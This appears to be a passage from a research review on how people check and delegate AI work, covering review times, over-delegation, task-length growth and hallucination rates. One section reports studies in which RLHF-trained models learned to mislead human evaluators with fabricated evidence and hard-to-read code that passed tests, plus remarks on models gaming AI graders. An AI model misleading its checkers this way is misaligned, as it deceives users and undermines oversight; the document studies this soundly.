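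A better model can also mean fewer errors get past the checker. The exponential formula assumes that checking stays equally productive, but Huang and colleagues point out that early checks catch the obvious errors, while later ones need more demanding work such as recalculating the figures or consulting an expert. Suppose finding an error slows down in this way but still takes 10 minutes on average (a Weibull curve with shape 0.5), with the same costs as before. The best check then lets through errors on 2.4% of tasks when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, but on 0.7% when it is wrong 1% of the time. Quality improves well before checking stops, though by less than the tenfold improvement in the AI.

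Lijo also considers a checker who stops at the first error instead of always finishing the check. In the example with a threshold of 0.85%, the share of tasks on which errors escape then rises slightly as the AI improves, from 0.60% when the AI is wrong 30% of the time to 0.84% when it is wrong 2% of the time.

The constant escape rate is therefore specific to exponential search, and we shouldn't expect exactly 0.85% in practice. More generally, a careful checker checks less when the AI is better, which offsets some, all or occasionally more than all of the improvement in quality. The direction of the over-trust result is firmer, because Lijo proves that for any detection curve, a person who over-trusts the AI never checks for longer and never lets fewer errors through than a calibrated person.

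All of these cases assume that errors don't become harder to find as they become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) challenges this because human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so the burden of checking very accurate output can rise. In Lijo's example, halving the error rate from 10% to 5% should cut the loss from 18.3 minutes to 14.4. But if the finding time also doubled from 5 minutes to 10, the loss would rise to 21.3 minutes, and twice as many errors would escape. The first camp's claim that the loss shrinks for a fixed task therefore depends on the finding time not growing that fast.

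### How long review takes on professional work

The best-known figures for review time come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of tasks across 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks from their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the AI's output with a professional's, without being told which was which.

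These tasks took professionals an average of 404 minutes by hand. GPT-5 finished them in roughly 4.5 minutes, but the experts needed 109 minutes to assess an output and preferred GPT-5's to the professional's only 39% of the time. If an expert asks GPT-5 once, reviews the result and redoes the task from scratch whenever it isn't good enough, the average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times faster than working without AI. An expert who keeps asking until a result passes is 1.39 times faster.

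The same calculation gives 0.87 for GPT-4o, which the experts preferred only 12.5% of the time, so using it once and fixing the failures was slower than doing the work by hand. Better models therefore turned a loss of time into a gain here. The later conference version by Patwardhan and colleagues has the same review time and speeds.

Assuming that every failure is redone from scratch is pessimistic. Lijo instead assumes that failures take no time to fix, which gives a maximum speedup of 404 / (4.5 + 109), or about 3.6 times. Even a perfect AI could not exceed that if drafting still took 4.5 minutes and the expert still spent 109 minutes on each review. Instant drafting would raise the maximum only to 3.7 times.

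The 109 minutes may overstate review time, because it comes from graders who had to read an unfamiliar task and its files first, while people who delegate their own work already know what they want. The figure also stays the same as the AI improves, whereas a careful checker would spend less time on a more reliable AI. But the calculation assumes that review catches every bad result. Other experts rated about 3% of the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a professional's as catastrophic, for example because they gave the wrong diagnosis. That is at most about 2% of all outputs, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the speed estimates leave out the consequences of such mistakes.

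GDPval scores have risen a lot since GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professionals in 84.9% of comparisons. If the expert accepts all of those outputs and the other times stay the same, trying the model once and then making any needed repairs would be about 2.3 times faster than working by hand. This estimate is rough because the 84.9% includes ties, unlike the 39% for GPT-5, and OpenAI's announcement gives no new review times.

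The closest thing to a direct measurement is much lower. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used records of experts who did the same 220 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7. After weighting occupations by their share of the economy, it found that experts with AI took about 23% less time, including prompting, review and correction, so they were about 1.3 times as fast. Different people worked with and without AI, so differences between the two groups may explain some of the time saved.

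The experts with AI also seem to have produced better work. Zeinali and colleagues had an AI judge compare the results of experts with and without AI to those of another model, GLM 5.2. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the AI-assisted experts about half as often as it did the unassisted ones. The judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, so its verdicts are only moderately reliable. The result still suggests that some of the benefit of AI goes into higher quality, perhaps because people spend saved time improving the work as well as looking for errors, but nobody counted the errors that remained.

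### Tasks ten times as long

So far the task has stayed the same while the AI improved, but a better model also makes longer tasks possible. Suppose the numbers in Lijo's example describe a task that takes an hour by hand, on which the AI is wrong 10% of the time. The loss is then 18.3 minutes per hour of work replaced. Now suppose a better AI is wrong 10% of the time on a ten-hour task, and that the finding time, the repair time and the damage are all ten times as large.

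The threshold q† is then 50/5,900, the same as before, because the tenfold increases in κ and c − R cancel. The best checking time, κ × ln(q/q†), grows tenfold, as do repair and damage. The loss is therefore 183 minutes for ten hours of work, again 18.3 minutes per hour.

METR's curve suggests that the error rate could stay at 10%, because q does not change when the horizon and the task both become ten times longer. If people lengthened the tasks they delegate as fast as horizons grew, they would get more work done, but the loss per hour of work replaced would not shrink.

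Whether it grows depends on whether the time to find an error, or the damage the error does, rises faster than the length of the task. The table starts from the one-hour task and varies how each of these scales. Every ten-hour task has a 10% error rate and takes ten times as long to repair as the one-hour task.

| Task | Finding time (κ) | Damage (c) | Tasks with an escaped error | Loss per hour of work replaced |
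|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 5 min | 600 min | 0.85% | 18.3 min |
| Ten hours, both grow 10 times | 50 min | 6,000 min | 0.85% | 18.3 min |
| Ten hours, finding time grows 3 times | 15 min | 6,000 min | 0.25% | 8.0 min |
| Ten hours, finding time grows 30 times | 150 min | 6,000 min | 2.5% | 36.5 min |
| Ten hours, damage grows 30 times | 50 min | 18,000 min | 0.28% | 23.9 min |

The time it takes to find an error matters more than the damage the error does. If damage grows three times faster than the task, the loss per hour rises by only about 30%, because the checker checks for longer and fewer errors escape. If the time to find an error grows three times faster than the task, each minute of checking achieves less, so the loss per hour doubles and three times as many errors escape. This holds only if the checker knows how much damage errors do and bears that damage.

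The time needed to find errors plausibly grows at least in proportion to a document's length. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models a document that is equally likely to contain two false claims or none. To be 80% sure that a document passing the check is sound, a reviewer has to check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. That is half the claims in both cases, so the work grows in proportion to length if every claim takes equally long to check. To be 90% sure, the reviewer has to check 7 out of 10, or 53 out of 80.

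Errors in how the parts fit together could be much harder to find. Ten claims form 45 pairs that might contradict each other, and 80 claims form 3,160. Automatic tests make such errors easier to find, because a program can run a thousand tests almost as easily as ten. Measurements of how the time needed to find errors grows in long AI projects are therefore crucial evidence, especially where no such tests exist.

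The loss per hour also depends on how quickly people move to longer tasks. If the horizon grows tenfold but people delegate tasks only three times as long, the error rate on METR's curve falls from 10% to about 3% (with a slope β of 1). If the time spent finding errors, the repair work and the damage all grow in proportion to task length, the loss falls from 18.3 to about 12 minutes per hour of work replaced.

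## Do people hand over harder tasks as models improve?

The office worker in the earlier example lost more time per delegated task with a better model, because the new model made it worthwhile to delegate harder tasks. The overall error rate on delegated tasks, q, can rise for the same reason, even if the error rate on each task has fallen.

Usage records from 2026 suggest that people hand over much longer tasks as models improve, although nobody seems to have tracked how often AI fails at them. What people delegate depends on what they believe a model can do and how much of the harm from a mistake they would bear.

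### Guessing from a few answers

Nobody can try a model on every question, so people see a few of its answers and guess how well it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these guesses the "human generalization function". It maps a model's answer to one question to a person's belief that the model will answer another correctly. People then delegate the questions they believe the model can handle.

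In their example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model can do nothing else. The stronger one also gets multivariable calculus right, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Someone who tries the weaker model soon sees that it can only do arithmetic. Someone who tries the stronger one sees it solve advanced problems, concludes that it can do maths, and gives it everything.

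Suppose there are 100 arithmetic questions and 50 questions on each of two kinds of calculus. Users give the weaker model only the arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. They give the stronger model all 200 questions, and it gets 50 of the calculus questions wrong. Its error rate in use is therefore 25%, although it is at least as good as the weaker model on every question. Users also get 50 correct calculus answers from the stronger model, so it leaves them worse off only if the harm from a wrong answer exceeds the benefit of a right one.

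Vafa and colleagues prove that, for almost any pair of models, the stronger one can score lower than the weaker one, depending on which questions users give each. The proof assumes that the stronger model can answer everything the weaker one can but fails at least one question, and that the weaker model gets at least one right. If a user gives the stronger model only a question it fails, and the weaker model only a question it can answer, the stronger one scores 0% and the weaker one 100%. The proof doesn't show how often people choose this badly.

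### The survey

To find out how people generalise from a language model's answers, Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey with questions from 79 tasks in two standard AI benchmarks. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then estimated again. In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers favoured pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds in later rounds. They collected 18,972 judgements in total.

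They trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their beliefs. Given one pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one pair that didn't, BERT could tell them apart about 81% of the time. They then used BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs about eight models, from the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca to GPT-4, and compared those predicted beliefs with the models' real answers.

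When trusting a wrong answer and doubting a right one counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models, at 0.569 against 0.466 for Alpaca. When trusting a wrong answer counted as 99 times worse, as it would for a cautious user who delegates only when at least 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are serious.

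The gap is small, and the scoring method limits what it means. It divides each model's score by the highest score the model could have had, given how many questions it got wrong. At the 99% setting, the result depends almost entirely on how confident people were in the model on the questions it failed, and a model gets hardly any credit for failing fewer. Both scores imply an average confidence of a little over 60% on those questions. People were therefore about as bad at guessing where GPT-4 would fail as where Alpaca would, but GPT-4 failed less often, so a person relying on it could easily lose less overall.

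All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on newer ones. The finding that people can't tell where a model will fail may well still hold, because it concerns people's guesses. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), which observed people using AI agents for the first time, participants also judged what an agent could do after seeing its results. Some hesitated before each prompt because they had no idea how much the agent would do in response, a habit the study calls "prompt gambling".

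### Judging AI by what people find hard

A small side experiment by Vafa and colleagues found that people are better at predicting other people's answers than AI's. One explanation, from Dreyfuss and Raux's *Human Learning about AI* (2025), is that people assume that what is hard for a human is hard for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 problems from an international school maths test to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and people 67%, and ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers still expected it to do worse on the problems people find hard. As problems got harder for people, forecasts of ChatGPT's success fell about half as steeply as forecasts for another person, although accurate forecasts for ChatGPT would not have fallen at all.

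People who treat ability as a single quantity expect an AI that beats humans at one kind of problem to beat them at other kinds too. Dreyfuss and Raux show that this reasoning leads people to use AI for everything or for nothing, even when using it for only some tasks would be best.

In one experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a maths problem to a human or an AI, and learned after each one whether their pick had succeeded. The AI got 66% of both easy and hard problems right, while humans got 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. At the end, participants assigned 10 problems of each kind. The best choice was to give the easy ones to humans and the hard ones to the AI.

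When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants gave it all 20 problems, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". The best assignment gets 14.4 of the 20 problems right on average, giving them all to the AI gets 13.2, and giving them all to humans gets 10.1. In this setting, relying only on the AI therefore meant 1.2 fewer correct answers than the best assignment, while relying only on humans meant 4.3 fewer.

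Dreyfuss and Raux also model how people respond as AI improves. They predict that people will adopt AI later than they should, because its failures on easy tasks make it look incompetent, and will then give it tasks that humans still do better. This prediction is theoretical, but it describes how improving AI could turn too little delegation into too much.

A second experiment supports the first half of that path. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers from a parenting-advice chatbot. Some saw answers that misunderstood the question in a way a person might, and others saw equally useless answers that were further off the point. Afterwards, 49% of the first group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of the second. Strange mistakes seem to put people off, so a model that stops making them may gain more trust than its overall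 improvement justifies.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected much the same but didn't find it. They registered their hypotheses in advance and showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed at one, three or five of them, and the failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a prize of 50 cents for each success. A random price decided whether they got to use it, so it was best to bid exactly what they thought using it was worth.

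More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.16). The researchers had also predicted that this gap would widen after several errors, but it did not. The study was large enough to detect a difference of about 5 cents but not one of a cent or two, so a small effect remains possible. Failures on easy diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of AI slightly more than failures on hard ones.

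Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of failures if it is easy to learn, as it was here, because the failures were at one end of the scale. That would reconcile the result with Dreyfuss and Raux's, but it is not very reassuring, because real failures rarely follow such a simple pattern.

The bids also changed surprisingly little. For someone indifferent to risk, a bid of 27 cents for a 50-cent prize implies a 54% chance of success, and 21 cents implies 42%. The implied chance of success therefore fell by only 12 percentage points, although the tool's failure rate had risen by 40. Some caution was reasonable, because ten examples are not much evidence and participants had to write their own prompts. But people who react this weakly to a tool's record will also be slow to trust a better model, and will delegate too little for a while.

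### Why the gaps don't close by themselves

If models improved evenly, people's guesses would matter less over time. Gans, whose bridge example showed that a walker covers most of the distance on the longest spans, proves a more general version. When the points where an AI is reliable are randomly placed, the average task falls in a gap twice as long as the average gap. Adding points shortens the gaps, but the ratio stays at two. Improvement therefore makes every task safer on average but leaves the AI just as uneven.

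He also compares a user who can see the gaps with one who can't. The table applies his formulas, in which R is three times the product of the AI's coverage and the user's tolerance for error. A value of 1 is the benefit of a perfect answer, and 0 is the result of not using AI.

| R | Uses AI for everything | Uses AI only where it is reliable enough | Loss from not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.18 | 1.18 |
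| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.002 |

If a user's work stays the same, two doublings of coverage nearly eliminate the loss from not knowing where the AI fails. But if a user at R = 1 gets a model with twice the coverage and then moves to work that tolerates only a quarter as much error, R falls to 0.5, and using AI for everything becomes much worse than not using it. The same improvement can therefore lead to either row of the table, depending on how much more demanding the user's work becomes.

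The constant ratio comes from assuming that reliable points appear at random. In practice, developers also look for a model's worst failures and train on them, which Gans calls improving regularity, so the spacing could become more even. With perfectly even spacing, the average error would be half as large for the same coverage.

In mid-2026, leading models still failed at some tasks that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six of them on 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops or the separate regions of a drawing. GPT-5.5 did best and solved nine. Claude Fable 5, among the strongest models at reasoning and coding, solved three. Three people averaged 96%. Newer models have come out since, and ARC-AGI-3 scores rose so fast in 2026 that this gap may not last long either. The six models also tended to solve different problems, so someone who has learned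 where one model fails can't assume that the next one fails in the same places.

### Delegating too much without any mistake

In the cases so far, people delegate too much because they guess wrongly. But the worker in the earlier illustration from Huang and colleagues delegated too much without misjudging the AI. In the same model, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, a better AI can cause this second kind of over-delegation.

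Suppose the stakes are the same as in that illustration, 14 units for the worker and 26 for the employer, but the task takes 1 unit of effort instead of 4. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and can't spot any of the AI's errors. Delegating saves the worker 1 unit of effort, but the expected loss is 14 units times the drop in the chance of success. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, that loss is 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 units, so the worker does the task by hand. If a better AI succeeds 70% of the time, the loss is 0.7 units, so the worker delegates. The AI has improved by five percentage points, but the share of tasks done correctly has dropped from 75% to 70%.

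The employer loses 26 × 0.05 = 1.3 units from the extra failures and gains only 0.3 from the effort saved. The better AI leaves the worker slightly better off and the employer 1 unit worse off.

A colleague who can check the AI's work gets the opposite result. The next table gives both workers' success rates, calculated with the formulas in Huang et al. The colleague has a checking skill of 0.5 on that paper's scale from 0 to 1, and redoes the task by hand after finding an error.

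| AI's success rate | Worker who can't spot errors | Worker who can check |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 75% (by hand) | 77% |
| 70% | 70% (delegates) | 79% |
| 75% | 75% (delegates) | 82% |
| 80% | 80% (delegates) | 84% |

The fall in quality is temporary. It starts when the AI's success rate passes about 68%, because 14 × (0.75 − 0.68) is roughly 1, and ends at 75%, when the AI is as good as the worker. If the AI's success on the task follows METR's curve and its time horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, the rise from 68% to 75% takes roughly two to four months, depending on the curve's slope.

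The range is wider for tasks that take more effort. If the task takes 4 units of effort instead of 1, the worker delegates as soon as the AI succeeds 46% of the time. On the same assumptions, the AI then takes about 8 to 13 months to catch up with the worker. Over-trust also widens the range, since a worker who overestimates the AI's success rate by five percentage points will hand over the one-unit task once the true rate reaches 63%.

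After that, the loss on this task disappears, but the next harder task may be about to enter the same range. If another always follows, an employer could see such failures for years, each time in different work. The failures would be concentrated in tasks that take a lot of effort but matter little to the person doing them. If the worker's stakes rose in proportion to the effort, the range would be no wider for hard tasks than for easy ones.

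Huang and colleagues chose these illustrative numbers to make such reversals visible, and nobody has measured how many jobs fit them. The model does show that teaching people where AI fails would not be enough to eliminate over-delegation. That would also take better checking, or making the worker bear more of the consequences of a failure. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding people for checking reduces the fall in quality if the employer can observe the checking.

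### When tasks grow as fast as the horizon

On METR's curve, the AI's failure rate q depends only on the slope β and on how long the task is compared with the model's 50% horizon. If β stays the same, q stops falling when people lengthen their tasks as fast as the horizon grows. For a person who always delegates tasks that are a fixed fraction k of the horizon, q = k^β / (1 + k^β). If k is a quarter and β is 1, the AI fails 20% of the time, whether its horizon is one hour or one month.

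With a one-hour horizon, this person delegates 15-minute tasks, and one in five fails. With a 12-hour horizon, only 2% of 15-minute tasks fail, but the person now delegates three-hour tasks, and one in five still fails. The work lost per hour delegated is still 12 minutes, but each failed task would take a skilled person three hours to redo by hand instead of 15 minutes.

The error rate changes if task length grows faster or slower than the horizon. If the horizon doubles and people delegate tasks four times as long, k doubles and the error rate rises from 20% to 33%. If the horizon doubles and people don't lengthen their tasks, the error rate falls to 11%.

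The formula is less reliable for short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so people who moved from two-minute requests to half-hour ones probably saw their error rate fall even if they lengthened their tasks as fast as the horizon grew. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of task length, as the formula assumes.

### Have people's tasks grown that fast?

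The best data come from Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by OpenAI staff, used an automated classifier to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. The sample was a random 0.1% of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data.

| Share of active users who sent at least one request estimated to take a person | December 2025 | May 2026 |
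|---|---|---|
| 1 hour or more | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| 8 hours or more | 2.1% | 25.6% |

These shares allow a rough comparison with METR's horizons. If the length of each user's longest request follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the typical user's longest request amounted to about 38 minutes of human work in December and 2.5 hours in May. That is a fourfold increase in five months, compared with about 2.2-fold for horizons at METR's rate of doubling.

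The longest tasks people request therefore seem to have grown faster than the length of tasks models can complete. If AI failed at 20% of the longest requests in December, METR's curve would put its failure rate on the longest requests in May at 26% to 31%, even though it had become less likely to fail at any given request.

Several things could make this estimate too high. A user's longest request tends to get longer as they send more requests, even if their typical request hasn't changed, and use of Codex was growing quickly. The classifier guesses durations from the text of the request, and people can easily write ambitious requests. Johnston and colleagues also found that the first message in a conversation is more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour's work. Users then refine the result in smaller steps, so an initial failure may not be final. The figures support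 the claim that people hand over harder tasks as models improve, but they don't establish a precise rate.

The people using Codex have changed as well. Weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, and growth was faster among non-developers. Johnston and colleagues point out that software is comparatively easy to verify, so some of the new users are probably delegating work that is harder to check than code.

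Better models only partly explain these changes. In June 2026, almost all OpenAI staff used Codex every week. Over four weeks, 17.3% of users with business accounts used it, and under 1% of those with personal accounts. Johnston and colleagues reason that if capability alone drove use, use would be similar wherever the same model was available. In an experiment reported in *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), 73 people managed a website's content through ordinary menus, an AI assistant or both. Differences between people accounted for about half the variation in how much they used the assistant, far more than differences between tasks did. People who delegate mostly out of habit will delegate too much on some tasks and too little on others, and a better model will change that only slowly.

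People also delegate tasks they would never have tried without AI. *Atria Dawn* (2026), an account of an AI research and development project, covers 769 task records from 56 participants in August and September 2026. Participants estimated how long their own part of each task would have taken without AI. They put 27.3% of the tasks at more than eight hours and called another 33.2% infeasible. For the infeasible tasks, they could only use the AI's result, check it more, or drop the task. The benefit of delegating such work can be very large, but participants had no experience of doing it themselves to compare the result with.

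### The error rate on tasks people choose

The length of requests doesn't show whether longer tasks have raised the error rate, and direct measurements are scarce. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected real sessions between people and coding agents. A language model rated how well each session had fulfilled the user's request, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. The researchers read the 50 worst sessions and found that in most of them the user had stopped the agent early or the agent had done something unrelated to the request. Users notice such failures at once, but the ratings would probably miss a bug that surfaced a month later. A single snapshot also can't show whether the error rate is rising or falling.

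*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have published on AI's work inside their own companies. The comparison uses the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Estimates of this length based on converting models' general benchmark scores into METR horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

A gap that large matters to anyone who uses published horizons to decide what to delegate. Suppose a manager reads that a model completes tasks of a certain length 80% of the time and hands over real work of that length. If the horizon on real work is 33 times shorter and METR's slopes apply, the model succeeds between 11% and 33% of the time. The estimates Naam criticises are extrapolations, and METR warns that its tasks are tidier than most paid work, so the manager would be ignoring these caveats.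 People who learn from their own results should be better at choosing what to delegate.

Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. He takes this as evidence that AI is improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. Another possibility is that as the models got better, staff handed over messier tasks of about the same length, which would hold down the measured horizon even if every individual task had become easier for the AI. To tell these apart, a company would have to give October's model a sample of the tasks its staff delegated in June.

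## Are the errors that remain harder to notice?

A better model makes fewer errors on a given task, but people can lose more time overall if the remaining errors take much longer to find. How much longer depends on why people miss them.

An error can go unnoticed because it looks right, because the AI gives no sign of doubt, or because the checker doesn't know the subject. Suppose an AI prepares accounts for the sports club's treasurer and makes one error of each kind. It gives a wrong but plausible total, guesses, without saying so, an amount on a receipt too blurred to read, and breaks a tax rule that the treasurer has never heard of. The treasurer could find the wrong total by adding up the column again, and the AI could have flagged the guess in a short note, but the treasurer wouldn't find the tax error however long they checked the entry.

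### Wrong answers that look right

Developers and users notice obvious errors first, so training tends to remove those first, and the remaining errors are harder to spot on average. Suppose a checker needs 2 minutes on average to find an obvious error and 30 to find a subtle one. As in Lijo's example, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error causes a loss of 600 minutes. The table shows the best result a careful checker can get with an old model and with two possible successors.

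| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Average finding time | Loss per task | Tasks with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 8% | 2% | 7.6 min | 18.8 min | 1.8% |
| New model, obvious errors mostly gone | 1% | 2% | 20.7 min | 15.3 min | 2.0% |
| New model, some obvious errors now subtle | 1% | 4% | 24.4 min | 25.9 min | 3.6% |

In the second row, the average time to find an error nearly triples, yet the loss falls because the old model already made every error that remains. Removing some errors and leaving the rest unchanged can't increase a calibrated checker's loss on a fixed task. In the last row, the new model makes half as many errors, but some that used to be obvious now look right, and the loss rises by more than a third. The loss therefore depends heavily on whether training only removes errors or also makes some of them harder to notice.

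Training on human approval can make the remaining errors harder to notice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer trains the first model to score well on those predictions. A wrong answer that convinces people therefore scores as well as a right one.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect. One small model answered questions about a long passage, and another wrote short programs. They compared each model before and after RLHF on the same 250 questions or programming problems. For the passage questions, they tried two rewards, one based on judgements of that task and one based on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because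 a pilot study found that people check a program with only 2.4 simple tests on average.

Then 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten engineering and computing students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. The next table covers only the items that both versions got wrong.

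| Share of wrong outputs that people approved | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models got hardly any more answers right. Selection can't explain the difference, because the questions are the same in both columns of the table. The students spent about nine minutes on each program, so by the exponential formula the time needed to find an error rose from roughly 7 minutes to nearly 13. The formula doesn't suit the questions about passages, where people chose between two answers and could be right by guessing. On those questions, people approved more than half of the wrong answers after RLHF, which is worse than chance, so the models' arguments were actively misleading.

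The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. In one example, a program like this passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% and was easier to recognize as wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, the models misled people far less, so the imperfect reward probably caused the problem.

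Those models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and three minutes is too short to read a passage of roughly 3,700 words. Developers also now train heavily on tasks where a program can check the answer, which rewards being right. But much paid work has no such check, and training for it still depends on the opinion of a person or another AI. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted, though this is an impression and not a measurement.

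Training a model to have a manner that people like can also raise its error rate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to sound warmer gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 4.9 points on trivia and 8.6 on medical questions.

### Guesses without a sign of doubt

When an AI says it doesn't know, the user notices the failure almost immediately. Early language models rarely admitted ignorance, but their failures were often about as easy to notice.

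*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and the open BLOOM family. The models answered questions in five areas, including addition, anagrams and science, with 15 wordings of the prompt in each. The study classed every response as correct, wrong or avoidant. Larger models that were also trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. The older models' failures were easier to see, but those models weren't necessarily more aware of their limits, because "avoidant" responses included text that simply never answered the question.

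In a separate study, Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge the models' answers, and people often missed errors on difficult questions. Even among easy questions, the researchers found no level of difficulty at which either the models made no errors or people reliably caught them. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models guess, starting with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. The paper proves that producing valid statements is harder than recognising them. A model's rate of false statements is, roughly, at least twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is valid. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out. If a fifth of the birthdays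 in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns none, any guess with some chance of success is better than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for declining. They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For a model with probability p of being right, a guess is then worth

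p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only if the model's confidence p is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from a firm that benchmarks AI models, in effect sets the threshold at 50%, because a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of a model's responses other than correct answers that were wrong, rather than partial answers or refusals. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5,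 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The rate leaves out the questions a model got right, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are wrong. The next table combines the rates with the models' scores to give rounded results per 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Share of full answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
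| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |

Opus 5.5 has the most knowledge of the three models, but about one in five of its full answers is wrong, compared with one in 24 for Argon. Argon answers far fewer questions, so for a user who can't check the answers, it is a better choice than Opus 5.5 only if a wrong answer does at least 15% more harm than a right one does good. Carbon is a better choice than Opus 5.5 for that user even if a wrong answer does only 60% as much harm as a right one does good.

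How readily a model expresses doubt therefore depends on how its developer trains it, not on capability alone. Carbon is more accurate than Argon but guesses more often. OpenAI's rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's rate has fallen a long way from the 88% that Gemini 3 Pro had on an older version of the test, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The newer version dropped questions that had become too easy, but that probably explains little of the fall, because the rate counts only questions a model failed to answer correctly.

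Wrong answers have also become rarer relative to right ones. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Carbon now gives more than ten right answers for each wrong one.

Developers have a new reason to reduce guessing. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index it uses to rank models, giving 10% of the weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to not guessing. Kalai and colleagues had asked for this kind of change to leading scoreboards. If the 5% simply rewards a low hallucination rate, a model that knows 60% of the answers and declines the rest gains from guessing only when its guess is at least 56% likely to be right. Most of the index still tests coding, science and office work, where declining a task probably earns nothing.

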